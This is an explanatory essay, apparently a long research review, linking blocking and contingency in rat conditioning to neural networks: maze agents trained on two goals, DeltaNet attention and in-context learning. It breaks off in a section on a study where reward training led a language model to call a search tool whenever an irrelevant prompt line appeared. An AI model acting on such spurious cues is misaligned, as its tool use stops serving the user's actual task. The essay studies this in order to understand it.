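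Kamin also suspected that overshadowing was a form of blocking: the animal learns about the stronger cue first, and that cue then blocks the weaker one. When the shock was weak, a light almost completely overshadowed a faint noise. When the shock was strong, rats learned about either cue very quickly, and the overshadowing disappeared. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each cue's share of the learning depends on its salience and not on the strength of the shock, so this result seems to support Kamin's idea. But a stronger shock also raises λ, the total to be shared, so even a small share might have been enough to stop a rat from pressing, and the test would then have missed the overshadowing.

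### Five explanations

Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish theories in which a predicted outcome loses its ability to produce learning from theories in which the cue becomes ineffective. The Rescorla–Wagner rule belongs to the first group, the attentional models of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall belong to the second, and two later accounts belong to neither.

| Account | Why the animal does not respond to X | Distinctive prediction |
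|---|---|---|
| Rescorla–Wagner | The outcome is no surprise | Blocking from the first compound trial |
| Mackintosh | Attention goes to A, the better predictor | Fast new learning about A |
| Pearce–Hall | Attention fades when outcomes are certain | Slow new learning about A |
| Comparator hypothesis | It has learned about X, but A suppresses the response | Response to X recovers if A loses its meaning |
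| Causal inference | It concludes that X adds nothing | No blocking if the effects of cues do not add up |

The attentional theories need at least one compound trial to reduce attention to X. In the revised Pearce–Hall model that Fixman and colleagues implement, attention to a cue after each trial becomes

α_new = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ)α_old

where γ sets how much the latest trial counts. (For simplicity, ΣV here is the animal's net prediction.) Suppose that a new light starts with α = 1, the noise leaves an error of 0.058, and γ is 0.9. After one compound trial, attention to the light falls to 0.9 × 0.058 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. The model calculates a cue's gain from its attention and λ, rather than from the remaining error, so the first compound trial should teach the animal as much about the light as it would teach an untrained animal.

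Kamin's finding that rats learned from only the first compound trial seems to fit learned inattention. But the rats feared the noise and light together a little less than the noise alone, so the first shock may have been somewhat surprising, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule would then also predict some learning. Later researchers found blocking after a single compound trial, which supports the rule, although not every study has found it. An experiment on eyeblinks in rabbits also favoured prediction error over learned inattention. However, first-trial blocking doesn't count against every attentional model. The extended version of Mackintosh's model that Fixman and colleagues implement also predicts it, because it multiplies each cue's gain by the shared error.

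According to the comparator hypothesis, the animal learns about X normally. When X appears in the test, it reminds the animal of A, and the stronger the links from X to A and from A to the shock, the less the animal responds to X. Weakening the link between A and the shock should therefore increase the response to X. Kamin had tried this by presenting the noise (A) 12 times without a shock after compound training, but the rats still did not fear the light (X). *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS* (Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller, 1999) reports that blocking remained after 200 such presentations, but that the response to the blocked cue recovered after 800. The response recovered only for the cue that had appeared together with the extinguished one.

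This result, like the recovery of overshadowed cues, doesn't fit the Rescorla–Wagner rule, under which an animal learns only about cues that are present. It doesn't prove the comparator hypothesis either, since an animal could instead revise what it has learned about an absent cue. Peter Holland reported in the same year that extinguishing the blocking cue did not restore the response.

Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Reasoning Rats*, proposed that rats draw something like a causal inference. If A causes a shock, and A and X together cause the same shock, then X probably contributes nothing. This inference holds only if two causes together would normally produce a bigger effect than one. The researchers therefore first taught some rats that two other cues, each of which signalled a shock, signalled the same shock when they appeared together. *Is reasoning in rats really unreasonable?*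 (2011) recounts that this "subadditive" training abolished blocking, as it had in people. The result is hard to explain with the simple error-correction rule, because the other two cues play no part in the later training. The 2011 article also examines attempts to explain the result through association alone.

None of the five accounts explains all of these results. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains the basic effect and unblocking with the fewest assumptions, but recovery and subadditive training suggest that rats sometimes know more about X than the rule allows.

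### Fifteen failures

Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, wanted a procedure that reliably produced blocking so that they could study its causes. They expected no trouble, since some of them had obtained the effect before. In 15 experiments with rats and mice, some using shocks and others food, they never found a significant difference between the blocking group and its control. These were all the animal blocking experiments that their senior author had run or supervised since 2004, except two early failures with incomplete records, so publication bias can't have shaped the set.

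Part of their explanation is that many published experiments used comparison groups that could exaggerate blocking. A control group has to receive the same compound training as the blocking group without first learning that A predicts the outcome, and researchers have arranged this in several ways.

| What control animals receive first | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They are less used to the outcome, so may learn more from it |
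| The outcome without any signal | They may respond more in the test, perhaps because the chamber itself now predicts the outcome |
| A without the outcome, and B with it | A may become a weaker competitor, so that it overshadows X less |
| B with the outcome | They may treat A like B, and so already expect the outcome |

Kamin's main control group had no training before the trials with the light. Another group had the noise trials last and received as many shocks in total as the blocked rats, but its rats were still new to shocks when they learned about the light. So neither comparison fully separates the effect of having already learned about the noise from the effect of being used to shocks.

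Maes and colleagues used the last method in the table, in which the control animals first learn about a different cue. They consider it the best method in common use. It gives both groups the same experience of the outcome, and they differ only in which cue they learn about first.

In their last experiment, Maes and colleagues repeated a published study as exactly as possible, with a plan registered in advance. Sixty rats spent 15 days learning that a tone or a noise signalled food, then five days with one of these sounds and a light. The rats clearly told the two sounds apart, but neither the blocking group nor the control group looked for food when the light came on by itself. This result is hard to interpret because the control rats showed no response to the light that blocking could have reduced. A further day of training showed that the rats could learn about the light, and Maes and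 colleagues conclude that the sound had overshadowed it equally in both groups.

Two other experiments had the same problem. Across all 15 experiments, the results were about eight times as probable if there was no blocking effect as if there was one, or about six times without the three problematic experiments. But when the researchers added 11 blocking effects from their own earlier publications, the evidence favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1. They conclude that blocking is real but depends on conditions that nobody fully understands.

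### Cues from the same sense

In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto (2017) replied that newer theories do identify one of those conditions. In ten of the experiments, A and X were both sounds. Several models assume that animals tend to treat similar cues in a compound as a single new event. What the animal learned about A then carries over only partly to the compound, so the outcome is surprising again.

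For instance, suppose that A has a strength of 0.942 and only half of it carries over to the compound. The animal then predicts 0.47 and has 0.53 left to learn. If half of the new learning carries over to X in the test, X gets about 0.26, compared with 0.5 in an animal with no expectations about the compound. Blocking would still occur, but it would be much harder to detect than if all of A's strength had carried over.

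Soto also set aside the three experiments in which the control animals hardly responded. That left only two failures, both in mice, which he suggested could be due to chance or to the choice of cues. Tones may have been more salient than lights for these mice, which would make it hard for a light to block a tone. Other researchers had found that a light blocked a sound in mice only when the light's training continued well after responding had stopped increasing.

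Maes, Krypotos and colleagues rejected most of Soto's argument in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. Many successful blocking experiments, including some of their own, had used two sounds. The models that Soto cited predict no blocking at all only if the animal treats the compound as entirely new or, in one model, treats A, X and the compound as the same thing. The models have no rule for determining in advance when this will happen. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues had recorded responses during training in five of their ten experiments with two sounds. In three of these, responding did not fall when X was added to A, although incomplete carry-over predicts that it should. In the other two it fell, but not significantly. Two of Soto's three models also imply weak responding to X in both groups, but these animals responded strongly.

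Maes and colleagues make the stronger case on whether theory predicted their results. Soto acknowledged that, as far as he knew, nobody had directly tested whether blocking is weaker when the cues come from the same sense. Work on bees suggests that similarity between cues matters little, though rats may differ. Both sides accept that the relative salience of A and X can affect blocking.

The statistical part of their reply is less convincing. For each of the ten experiments with two sounds, they estimated at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, so the probability that all ten would fail was below 0.01%. But they based these estimates on published effect sizes, which they suspect are inflated. If the true chance of detecting blocking in each experiment was 30%, all ten would fail about 3% of the time. Four of these experiments had only four rats in each group.

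### What carries over to machines

The rat experiments justify looking for blocking in trained agents, but they can't be used to predict how large the effect will be. They also can't establish its cause, because prediction error, attention and failure to express what was learned can each produce the same weak response to X. Unblocking is more informative than blocking alone because it shows that X wasn't too faint to detect or too hard to learn.

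The choice of control matters as much for an agent as for a rat. An agent that skips the first stage has had less practice at general skills such as moving around and earning reward, so it may learn differently for reasons unrelated to A. A better comparison agent would spend the first stage earning the same reward from a different cue, B. Researchers would need to check that the comparison agent does not treat A like B, that it learns about X during compound training, and that the pretrained agent still follows A when X is present. If any of these checks fails, an absence of blocking is weak evidence about the learning rule.

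These checks are easier with machines. Kamin relied mainly on the first test trial, because each test without a shock taught the rat something new. Researchers can freeze a network's weights and test it thousands of times without changing it, or train copies of the same agent in different ways. They could extinguish A in one copy but not in another, then compare how each responds to X.

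## Blocking in machines: maze agents trained in two stages and linear attention

Researchers have looked for blocking in neural networks on two timescales. Brown and Young trained maze agents over millions of steps to pursue one object and then another, and measured how the first goal affected what the agents learned about the second. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, studied a kind of memory that forms associations while a language model reads a single prompt, and that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly. The maze experiments matter more for goal misgeneralization because those agents learned from reward.

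### Mazes with coloured shapes

In each episode, Brown and Young's agent starts in a new 8 × 8 maze, which it sees as an image. The maze contains a goal object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step.

The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red and black objects, which produced 96 agents trained on two goals in sequence. Another 190 agents had a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, in at least some of their mazes, for a total of 298 agents.

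Brown and Young measured the agents' learned preferences by putting pairs of objects in new mazes and recording which one each agent reached first, if it reached either. Adding green and two unfamiliar shapes brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Training had not determined how the agents should choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested whether a single score for each object could explain the choices. If so, an agent that chooses A three times as often as B, and B three times as often as C, should choose A nine times as often as C. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest, leaving out near-ties. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents' preferences were therefore consistent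 enough to justify asking how training produced them.

Shape influenced these preferences more than colour did. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses were the most salient feature. Black was the least salient, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. In the earlier experiments with yellow lines and gems, colour usually won, which is another reason to measure salience separately for each learner and each set of images.

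### Early goals persist and limit later ones

Agents kept their preferences from the first stage after training on the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though it also came to value crosses. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in comparison agents whose first goal had a different feature in its place.

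The result that resembles blocking appears when the two goals share a feature. One agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses. Its preference for red grew stronger, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. By itself, this comparison has the same weakness as Kamin's main control group, because the agent trained only on crosses had less experience of the task when it learned about them.

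Brown and Young's comparison across all the agents is better because the control agents also trained in two stages, but their first goal lacked the shared feature. For example, the control for an agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses might go from blue diamonds to red crosses. Both have practised moving around mazes and earning reward, and they differ only in whether red already predicts the reward when crosses appear. Maes and colleagues consider this type of control best for rats. The new feature still scored much lower in the agents whose goals shared a feature than in the controls.

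When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second than if it came first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### How the latent policy gradient model works

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It simulates a learner far simpler than the agents' networks, which have 4.8 million parameters each. In the simulation, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value V is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The probability that the learner goes for an object instead of reaching nothing is

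p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ⱽ)

The simulated learner trains on the same sequence of goals as the real agent. It receives reward for reaching the goal, plus an entropy bonus, which encourages it to keep its choices varied. If τ is the weight of this bonus and there is no distractor, each training step changes the values in proportion to

(1 − τV) × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) slows learning in any policy that already succeeds most of the time. The other factor comes from the entropy bonus and behaves like a prediction error. It shrinks to zero as V approaches a target of T = 1/τ and becomes negative if V rises above it. Like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and unlike a simple policy without the bonus, the simulated learner can therefore weaken features when their combined V exceeds the target.

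A matrix K determines how each change is divided among the features. Its diagonal entries measure how salient each feature is, and the other entries measure how far training on one feature affects the value of another. If a stage lasts until the goal reaches its target, the total change in the value of feature i is

ΔVᵢ = (T − V) × Kᵢ / (K_colour + K_shape)

Here V is the goal's value when the stage began. Kᵢ is the sum of feature i's two entries for the goal's colour and shape, and K_colour and K_shape are the same sums for the goal's own features. Brown and Young describe each stage as a projection, because training makes the smallest change to the model's underlying variables that brings the new goal up to its target. Values from earlier stages stay the same unless this change affects them.

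Suppose all features are equally salient and do not affect one another, every value starts at zero, and the target is 1. Each stage then raises the values of the goal's colour and shape by equal amounts until they sum to 1.

| Training so far | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue cross | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
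| Blue cross, then red ring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After red crosses, a red ring already has a value of 0.5 because of its colour, so red and ring each gain only 0.25. After blue crosses, a red ring starts with no value, so red and ring each gain 0.5. The example reproduces all three findings: the cross keeps its value, red ends up stronger because it appeared twice, and the ring gains half as much as it otherwise would. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same numbers.

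It also explains why blocking in these mazes should be partial. Kamin's rats learned about a noise alone before he added the light, so the noise could take nearly all the associative strength. Every object in the mazes has both a colour and a shape, so red has to share its value with a shape from the start and can't reach the full target in one stage.

### What the fitted saliences predict

Brown and Young estimated K from the agents' choices. The entry for red with itself is 4.516, the entry for cross with itself is 8.882, and the entry between them is −0.414. After training on red crosses from a starting value of zero, the shares are

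red: (4.516 − 0.414) / 12.57 = 0.33

cross: (8.882 − 0.414) / 12.57 = 0.67

So the cross gets about two thirds of the value, which matches the real agent's preference for crosses over red objects. The matrix also implies some effects on features absent from training. For instance, training on red crosses with a target of 1 should lower the value of rings to about −0.08. Perhaps the network partly learns to recognize a cross by how it differs from a ring.

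We can use the same matrix to calculate how strongly different features should block each other. These are the results for four of the sequences that Brown and Young trained, again with a starting value of zero and a target of 1.

| First goal | Second goal | Feature of interest | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | Red ring | Ring | 0.57 |
| Red cross | Red ring | Ring | 0.35 |
| Blue ring | Red cross | Red | 0.37 |
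| Blue cross | Red cross | Red | 0.07 |

Learning about red first should reduce later learning about the ring by about two fifths, while learning about the cross first should reduce later learning about red by about four fifths. A salient feature blocks more because it takes a larger share of the value in the first stage, and a faint one is blocked more because it gets a smaller share of what remains. Both sides in the dispute over failed rat experiments suspected that relative salience matters in this way. Brown and Young published scores for every agent, so it would be easy to check whether shapes block colours more than colours block shapes. The fairest check would use a matrix fitted only to agents with one goal, since the full matrix was fitted partly to the results being checked.

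### Does the order of training matter?

Brown and Young compared their model with several alternatives. The loss in this table measures how far the predicted probabilities of each choice are from the observed ones, and is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Model | Fitted and tested on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
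| Same, but ignores the order of the stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Separate values for combinations of features | 0.1605 | 0.2009 |
| No effects between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.3679 | 0.3776 |

The model that uses only the last stage does much worse than the four above it, which confirms that the effects of early training persist. The model with no effects between features is closest to the original Rescorla–Wagner rule. It improves when it can also learn values for combinations such as "red cross", which fits the idea that animals sometimes treat a compound as a new event. The full model does better still without such combinations, apparently because the effects between features matter more.

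The narrow gap between the first two rows is a problem for the blocking interpretation. Blocking depends on order, since Kamin's rats did learn about the light when the noise and light were presented together before the noise alone. But a model that ignores order fits all the agents almost as well.

Such a model can produce part of the apparent blocking. Suppose a learner with equal saliences trains on red crosses and red rings at the same time. Red settles at 0.67, and cross and ring at 0.33 each. If the crosses had been blue, the ring would have reached 0.5. The shared colour reduces learning about the ring even though neither goal came first. A low score for the new feature is therefore evidence that features compete, but not that the first goal blocked learning about the second.

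The evidence for blocking is that reversing the order of the goals changes the result. In the example with equal saliences, the model that ignores order gives the cross and the ring 0.33 each, whereas training on red crosses first gives the cross 0.5 and the ring 0.25. Brown and Young found a difference in this direction, but only for goals that share a feature, as the projection formula predicts.

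The small difference in overall fit is also weaker evidence against the model that uses order than it seems, because order should matter for only a minority of the agents. Of the 96 agents that had two goals and no distractors, 48 had goals with nothing in common and eight trained on the same object twice. With equal saliences, the two models make identical predictions for these 56 agents and differ only for the other 40. The model that uses order had a clearer advantage when Brown and Young fitted both models to one-stage agents, which contain no information about order, and used them to predict the two-stage agents.

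That test is also close to a real prediction, because the learning rule and the saliences were fixed without any data from agents with two goals. But the rule was presumably designed with such agents in mind. The prediction was fairly successful.

The main statistical weakness is that each training setup was run with only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds, which is reasonable for averages but not for individual agents. The 96 two-stage agents are also not independent, because they are copies of only 12 first-stage agents. If one of those 12 developed an unusually strong preference for red, all eight of its copies would have inherited it. This is a realistic concern because, in the maze experiments with coloured lines, agents that differed only in their seed sometimes preferred opposite colours.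 Repeating the two-stage training with ten seeds for each of the 12 first goals would address it.

According to the comparator hypothesis, blocked rats have learned about the light but do not show it. The same could be true of Brown and Young's agents and rings. All of the test mazes contained two objects, so a strong preference for red could make an agent ignore rings it would otherwise have pursued. The scores should correct for this if they describe the agents' choices accurately, but they do so only approximately. A maze containing only a blue ring would show more directly whether the agent had learned to pursue rings.

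### Loss of plasticity as a rival explanation

Neural networks often learn less well after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity. Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with this problem. If training on the first goal simply left the network less able to learn, new features would gain little value in the second stage, and the comparison with rats would be misleading.

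The problem does occur in agents of this kind. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO, the algorithm that Brown and Young used, over a series of rounds in which the environment changed. In a simple gridworld, the agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in 100 mazes per round. Agents that kept their weights from round to round earned less reward than agents that restarted with fresh weights, whether the researchers shuffled the pixels between rounds or only replaced the mazes with new ones of the same kind. They found the problem in CoinRun too.

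The cause is still uncertain. Juliani and Ash found that agents lost more plasticity when their weights had grown larger and when more of their units had "died", meaning that they no longer responded to anything. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that there is no consensus and that many of the proposed causes have counterexamples. They propose another cause for agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as robot arms, whose updates can become too large and unstable as they explore less. This is almost the opposite of blocking, in which updates become too small. The result may not apply to Brown and Young's agents, which choose among only four moves.

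A general loss of plasticity doesn't explain the maze results well. The control agents had trained on a first goal for just as long, so their networks should have lost about as much plasticity. A general loss should also make every second goal harder to learn, so agents should value second goals less than first goals whether or not the two share a feature. But Brown and Young saw a strong effect of order only when the goals shared a feature.

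The training reward also helps distinguish blocking from lost plasticity, because a blocked agent still earns plenty by following the old cue, while an agent that has lost plasticity earns less because it can't learn the new task. Brown and Young's example reward curves often drop when the goal changes and then recover quickly. For some sequences the reward doesn't drop at all, because the agent was already pursuing objects with a feature of the new goal and so had little reason to learn more.

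Regenerative regularization, a common remedy for loss of plasticity, wouldn't cleanly separate the two explanations. It keeps pulling the weights back towards their starting values, and Juliani and Ash had success with it. If it increased learning about the new feature, loss of plasticity might have been the problem. But it might also have weakened the agent's existing preference for red, which would restore the prediction error and undo the blocking. Researchers would need to check that the agent still preferred red.

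The maze results are much harder to distinguish from gradient starvation, the account in which a well-learned feature leaves too little gradient for others. Brown and Young's formula contains both mechanisms, since 1 − τV acts as a prediction error and p(1 − p) is the gradient term that vanishes. They estimated τ at 0.698, so the error reaches zero when V is about 1.43 and the probability of reaching the goal is 81%. At that point, p(1 − p) is still 0.16, compared with its maximum of 0.25, so learning in the simulation stops mainly because of the error term. But the real agents trained with an entropy bonus of only 0.01. The fitted τ may stand for other limits on the agents' performance, so it is weak evidence that their networks contain anything like a prediction error.

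A longer sequence of goals would help. With equal saliences and a target of 1, training on red crosses, red diamonds and then blue rings brings the value of red to 0.75 and the value of ring to 0.5. Together they give a red ring a value of 1.25, although the agent has never seen one. If the agent next trains on red rings, the formula predicts that red and ring will each lose 0.125, even though every red ring earns the full reward. If the agent had merely stopped learning because it had no gradient left, both values would stay the same.

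### A memory that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Blocking is easy to build into a network. Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, modelled neurons from the cerebral cortex with a learning rule that depends on surprise. When they trained their network on one cue for 100 trials and then added a second, the network learned almost nothing about the second cue. When they trained the two cues separately and then combined them, the network unlearned part of both. These results follow from the design, because the network calculates surprise by adding the two cues' predictions and subtracting the total from what happened. Vafidis and Rangel show that brain-like parts could produce blocking, but not that a network trained for some other purpose would.

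Qiao treats the two questions separately, first deriving what a learning rule implies and then testing whether trained networks behave that way. The paper studies attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier parts of its text. For each token, the model computes a key, which serves as an address, and a value, the content to store there. Later tokens produce queries that retrieve stored values. Standard (softmax) attention keeps every key and value and retrieves a weighted average of the values. Linear attention instead adds them all into one memory matrix of fixed size, S.

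The simplest form of linear attention adds each new value to the memory whatever is already there. DeltaNet, a more recent form, stores only what the memory did not predict:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜᵀ(vₜ − kₜSₜ₋₁)

Here k is the key, v is the value and β is a learning rate. If the key lists the cues present and the value is the outcome, then kS is the total prediction from those cues, ΣV, and the equation becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, likewise describes DeltaNet as writing the prediction error instead of the raw value.

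Alibaba Cloud's released *Qwen3.5* models use Gated DeltaNet, a version that also lets old associations fade. Qwen's published specifications for a 4-billion-parameter model list three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention.

### From an index of 0.94 to an index of 0.08

Qiao measures blocking by comparing the response to an added cue B in two conditions. In the blocked condition, cue A has already been paired with the outcome, while in the control condition an unrelated cue has been paired with it instead.

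blocking index = 1 − (response to B when blocked) / (response to B in the control)

For DeltaNet with a learning rate of α, p earlier trials with A, and cues that don't overlap, the index is exactly

1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

With α = 0.3 and p = 8, as in the earlier calculation for Kamin's rats, A leaves an error of 0.058. B then gains 0.058 times what it gains in the control condition, however many times A and B appear together, so the index is 0.942.

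To test whether this holds in trained networks, Qiao trained small networks with one or two layers to read between four and 16 pairs of cues and outcomes and then recall the right outcome for a cue. Their training never included a blocking experiment, but Qiao gave them one afterwards, inside a single prompt. One measure compared the direction of the network's output with the direction that represents the outcome. The other, a summation test, presented B together with a third cue that had its own outcome, and measured how far B shifted the output away from that outcome. These are the results for one-layer networks, next to those for the bare learning rules.

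| Type of attention | Corresponding animal theory | Bare rule | Trained, direction of output | Trained, summation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic linear attention | Contiguity | 0 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Linear attention with decay | Contiguity with a fading trace | 0 | −0.001 | 0.040 |
| DeltaNet | Rescorla–Wagner | 0.942 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| PH-attention | Pearce–Hall | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Softmax attention | None | 0 | – | 0.014 |

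The types of attention that correct their errors showed more blocking than the others on both measures, as the theory predicts. Two-layer networks gave the same order, although one of DeltaNet's averages depended heavily on one of three runs. PH-attention, Qiao's own design, gives each cue a learning rate that depends on how surprising its past outcomes were. It recalled no more accurately than DeltaNet.

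The much smaller effect in the trained networks isn't directly comparable to the 0.942 for the bare rule, because the bare rule's index measures the size of the response, while one of the tests on trained networks measures only its direction. A cue with a weak association can still point the output in the right direction, in which case the index from that test misses most of the blocking. Qiao therefore relies on the order of the results, not their size.

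Blocking also depends on how the network represents cues. The exact formula assumes that the key for A and B together is the sum of their separate keys. If the combined key is rescaled to a standard length, A's part of it shrinks by a factor of √2, and A predicts only 0.942/√2 = 0.67 of the outcome. Qiao measured a blocking index of 0.672 in this case. Soto similarly explains the failed rat experiments by proposing that an animal's prediction carries over only partly from A to the compound. Trained networks learn their own keys, so cues that look separate to the experimenter may not be separate in the network.

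Softmax attention shows no blocking because earlier trials with A do not affect what it retrieves for B. A query for B finds the places in the prompt where B appeared, and the outcome followed B in all of them. A single-layer model with only softmax attention should therefore learn from contiguity within a prompt. A model with more layers or more training could learn to compare cues in other ways. For example, the bare softmax rule loses half its response to a cue after equal numbers of trials with and without the outcome, whereas trained one-layer softmax networks lost 99%.

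Qiao also reports overshadowing in every form of linear attention, because a cue three times as strong as its companion produced a response about three times as large. But basic linear attention stores each cue independently, so the weaker cue would have been just as weak by itself, and the result isn't real overshadowing. The ratio was 3.04 for basic linear attention and 3.12 for DeltaNet, which shows that this measure hardly detects competition.

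### Learning within a prompt and learning in the weights

DeltaNet matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule only in how it forms associations while processing a prompt. As Qiao points out, the match does not extend to the slower process in which training adjusts the weights that produce keys, values and queries. The associations disappear with the prompt, whereas a goal that an agent learns from reward is stored in its weights, so the 0.942 in Qiao's formula can't be used to predict what a DeltaNet agent would learn to pursue in Brown and Young's mazes. A softmax agent could likewise show no blocking within a prompt but strong blocking over training.

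The order of examples can have opposite effects on the two kinds of learning. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports experiments with transformers, the networks behind most language models. The researchers either grouped related examples together or mixed them up, and they did this separately for the order within each prompt and the order across training steps. When they grouped examples within prompts but mixed them across training steps, the network generalized well to new combinations and kept what it had learned. When they mixed examples within prompts but grouped them across training steps, it generalized poorly and forgot much of its earlier training. (The paper calls this grouping "blocking", but it has nothing to do with Kamin's effect.)

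The two kinds of learning also affect each other. The network's weights changed little when it could work out the answer from its prompt, because its errors were small, and changed more when it could not. This resembles blocking across timescales, with the prompt as the cue that already predicts the outcome. The network learned from correct answers, not reward, but reward-based training might well work the same way. If every training prompt contained a hint sufficient to earn the reward, an agent might learn to use the hint and store little in its weights about how to succeed without it.

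## Irrelevant prompt cues that trigger tool calls: contingency and relevance

Prompts often contain features that accompany the right action without being a reason for it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model trained with reward to use a web search tool also began to search when the prompt contained an irrelevant line of text, even on math problems. Three animal findings from the 1960s suggest when a learner should pick up such a cue. Rats learn little about a cue that leaves the chance of a shock unchanged. They learn less about a cue when other cues presented with it predict the outcome better, and they connect some cues with some outcomes much more readily than with others.

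### Pairings without contingency

In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, Rescorla (1968) played 24 rats a two-minute tone 12 times in each of five two-hour sessions. Eight rats received 12 shocks per session at random times, an average of 2.4 of which fell during a tone. Another eight had the same schedule without the shocks that would have fallen outside a tone. The last eight received 2.4 shocks per session at random times. In later tests, the tone sharply reduced the rats' lever pressing for food only if all their shocks had come during tones. Neither of the other groups showed fear of the tone, although the rats with 12 random shocks had received just as many shocks during it, and those with 2.4 random shocks had received just as many in total.

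A larger experiment, with 80 rats in ten groups, varied both of the probabilities in ΔP. One group had a 40% chance of a shock in every two-minute period, with or without the tone. Another had a 10% chance during the tone and none at other times. Over the 60 tones of training, this works out at about 24 shocks during the tone for the 40% group and six for the 10% group, yet the 10% group feared the tone considerably more. Rats showed little or no fear whenever the two probabilities were equal. Rats with a 20% chance during the tone and 10% otherwise were reliably more afraid than rats with 20% throughout, so even a small difference mattered.

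### How well the companions predict

In the same year, Allan Wagner and colleagues showed that a cue's contingency doesn't by itself determine how much an animal learns about it. They always presented cue X to rats together with either cue A or cue B, and the outcome followed X half the time. For some rats, the outcome always followed A with X and never followed B with X. For the others, it followed each pair half the time. The second group, for which A and B predicted the outcome no better than X did, responded more to X alone. Psychologists call this the relative-validity effect.

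Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, repeated the experiment with sugar water as the reward. X was a clicking sound, and A and B were patterns on a screen. Each rat had 160 trials with each pair. The 16 rats with informative patterns visited the feeder less during the clicks than the 16 with uninformative ones (p = 0.007). *Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* reports the same effect in an experiment that measured how much a cue suppressed rats' licking.

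The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts this effect only if animals learn faster from a reward than from its absence. If the three cues are equally salient, X gains or loses as much on each trial as the cue paired with it, so its strength always equals the sum of A's and B's. With informative patterns, A and X must add up to 100 and B and X to zero, which leaves X at 33.3. With uninformative patterns and equal learning rates, each pair settles at 50, and X again ends at 33.3. If animals learn twice as fast from a reward, each uninformative pair settles at 66.7 and X at 44.4.

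Jones and Pearce also trained 16 rats that received sugar water after A alone and after A with X. Under the rule, A should eventually gain all the strength and X should have none. But these rats responded more to X than the rats with informative patterns did (p = 0.010), and the rule cannot produce both results with any choice of learning rates. Jones and Pearce suggest that a redundant cue's influence depends on its own relationship with the outcome and on how much attention it receives. If language models are similar, a redundant cue that always accompanies reward could keep more influence than the rule predicts.

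### Taste and sickness, light and shock

John Garcia and Robert Koelling published the best-known evidence for relevance in 1966. Their rats drank sweet water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. The experimenters then made some rats ill, in some cases with X-rays, and shocked others. They later tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. As Garcia (1981) recalls, the rats that had been ill avoided sweet water but not "bright, noisy" water, and the shocked rats did the opposite. After several journals rejected the paper, he and his colleagues ran a version with the size and taste of food pellets as the cues. Rats avoided the taste after illness and the size after shock.

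Differences in salience can't explain this pattern, because each cue worked well with one of the two outcomes. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce it either. The rule multiplies the cue's salience by the outcome's learning rate, so a cue that gains strength faster than another when paired with illness must also do so when paired with shock. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later review, notes that the original experiment lacked important controls but subsequent research supplied them.

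### Searching the web for help with arithmetic

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. The model could search the web or run Python code. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and no reward or penalty for using tools.

In each run, they added one cue to every question of one kind. None of the cues gave the model any reason to use a tool, but three suggested searching: a line that named a web index as the question's source, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in search-based systems. The other three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and a tag with the word "code".

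The researchers then tested the model on new mathematical questions with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This is how often the model searched after training in which the cue accompanied factual questions.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue / without | GSM8K, with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
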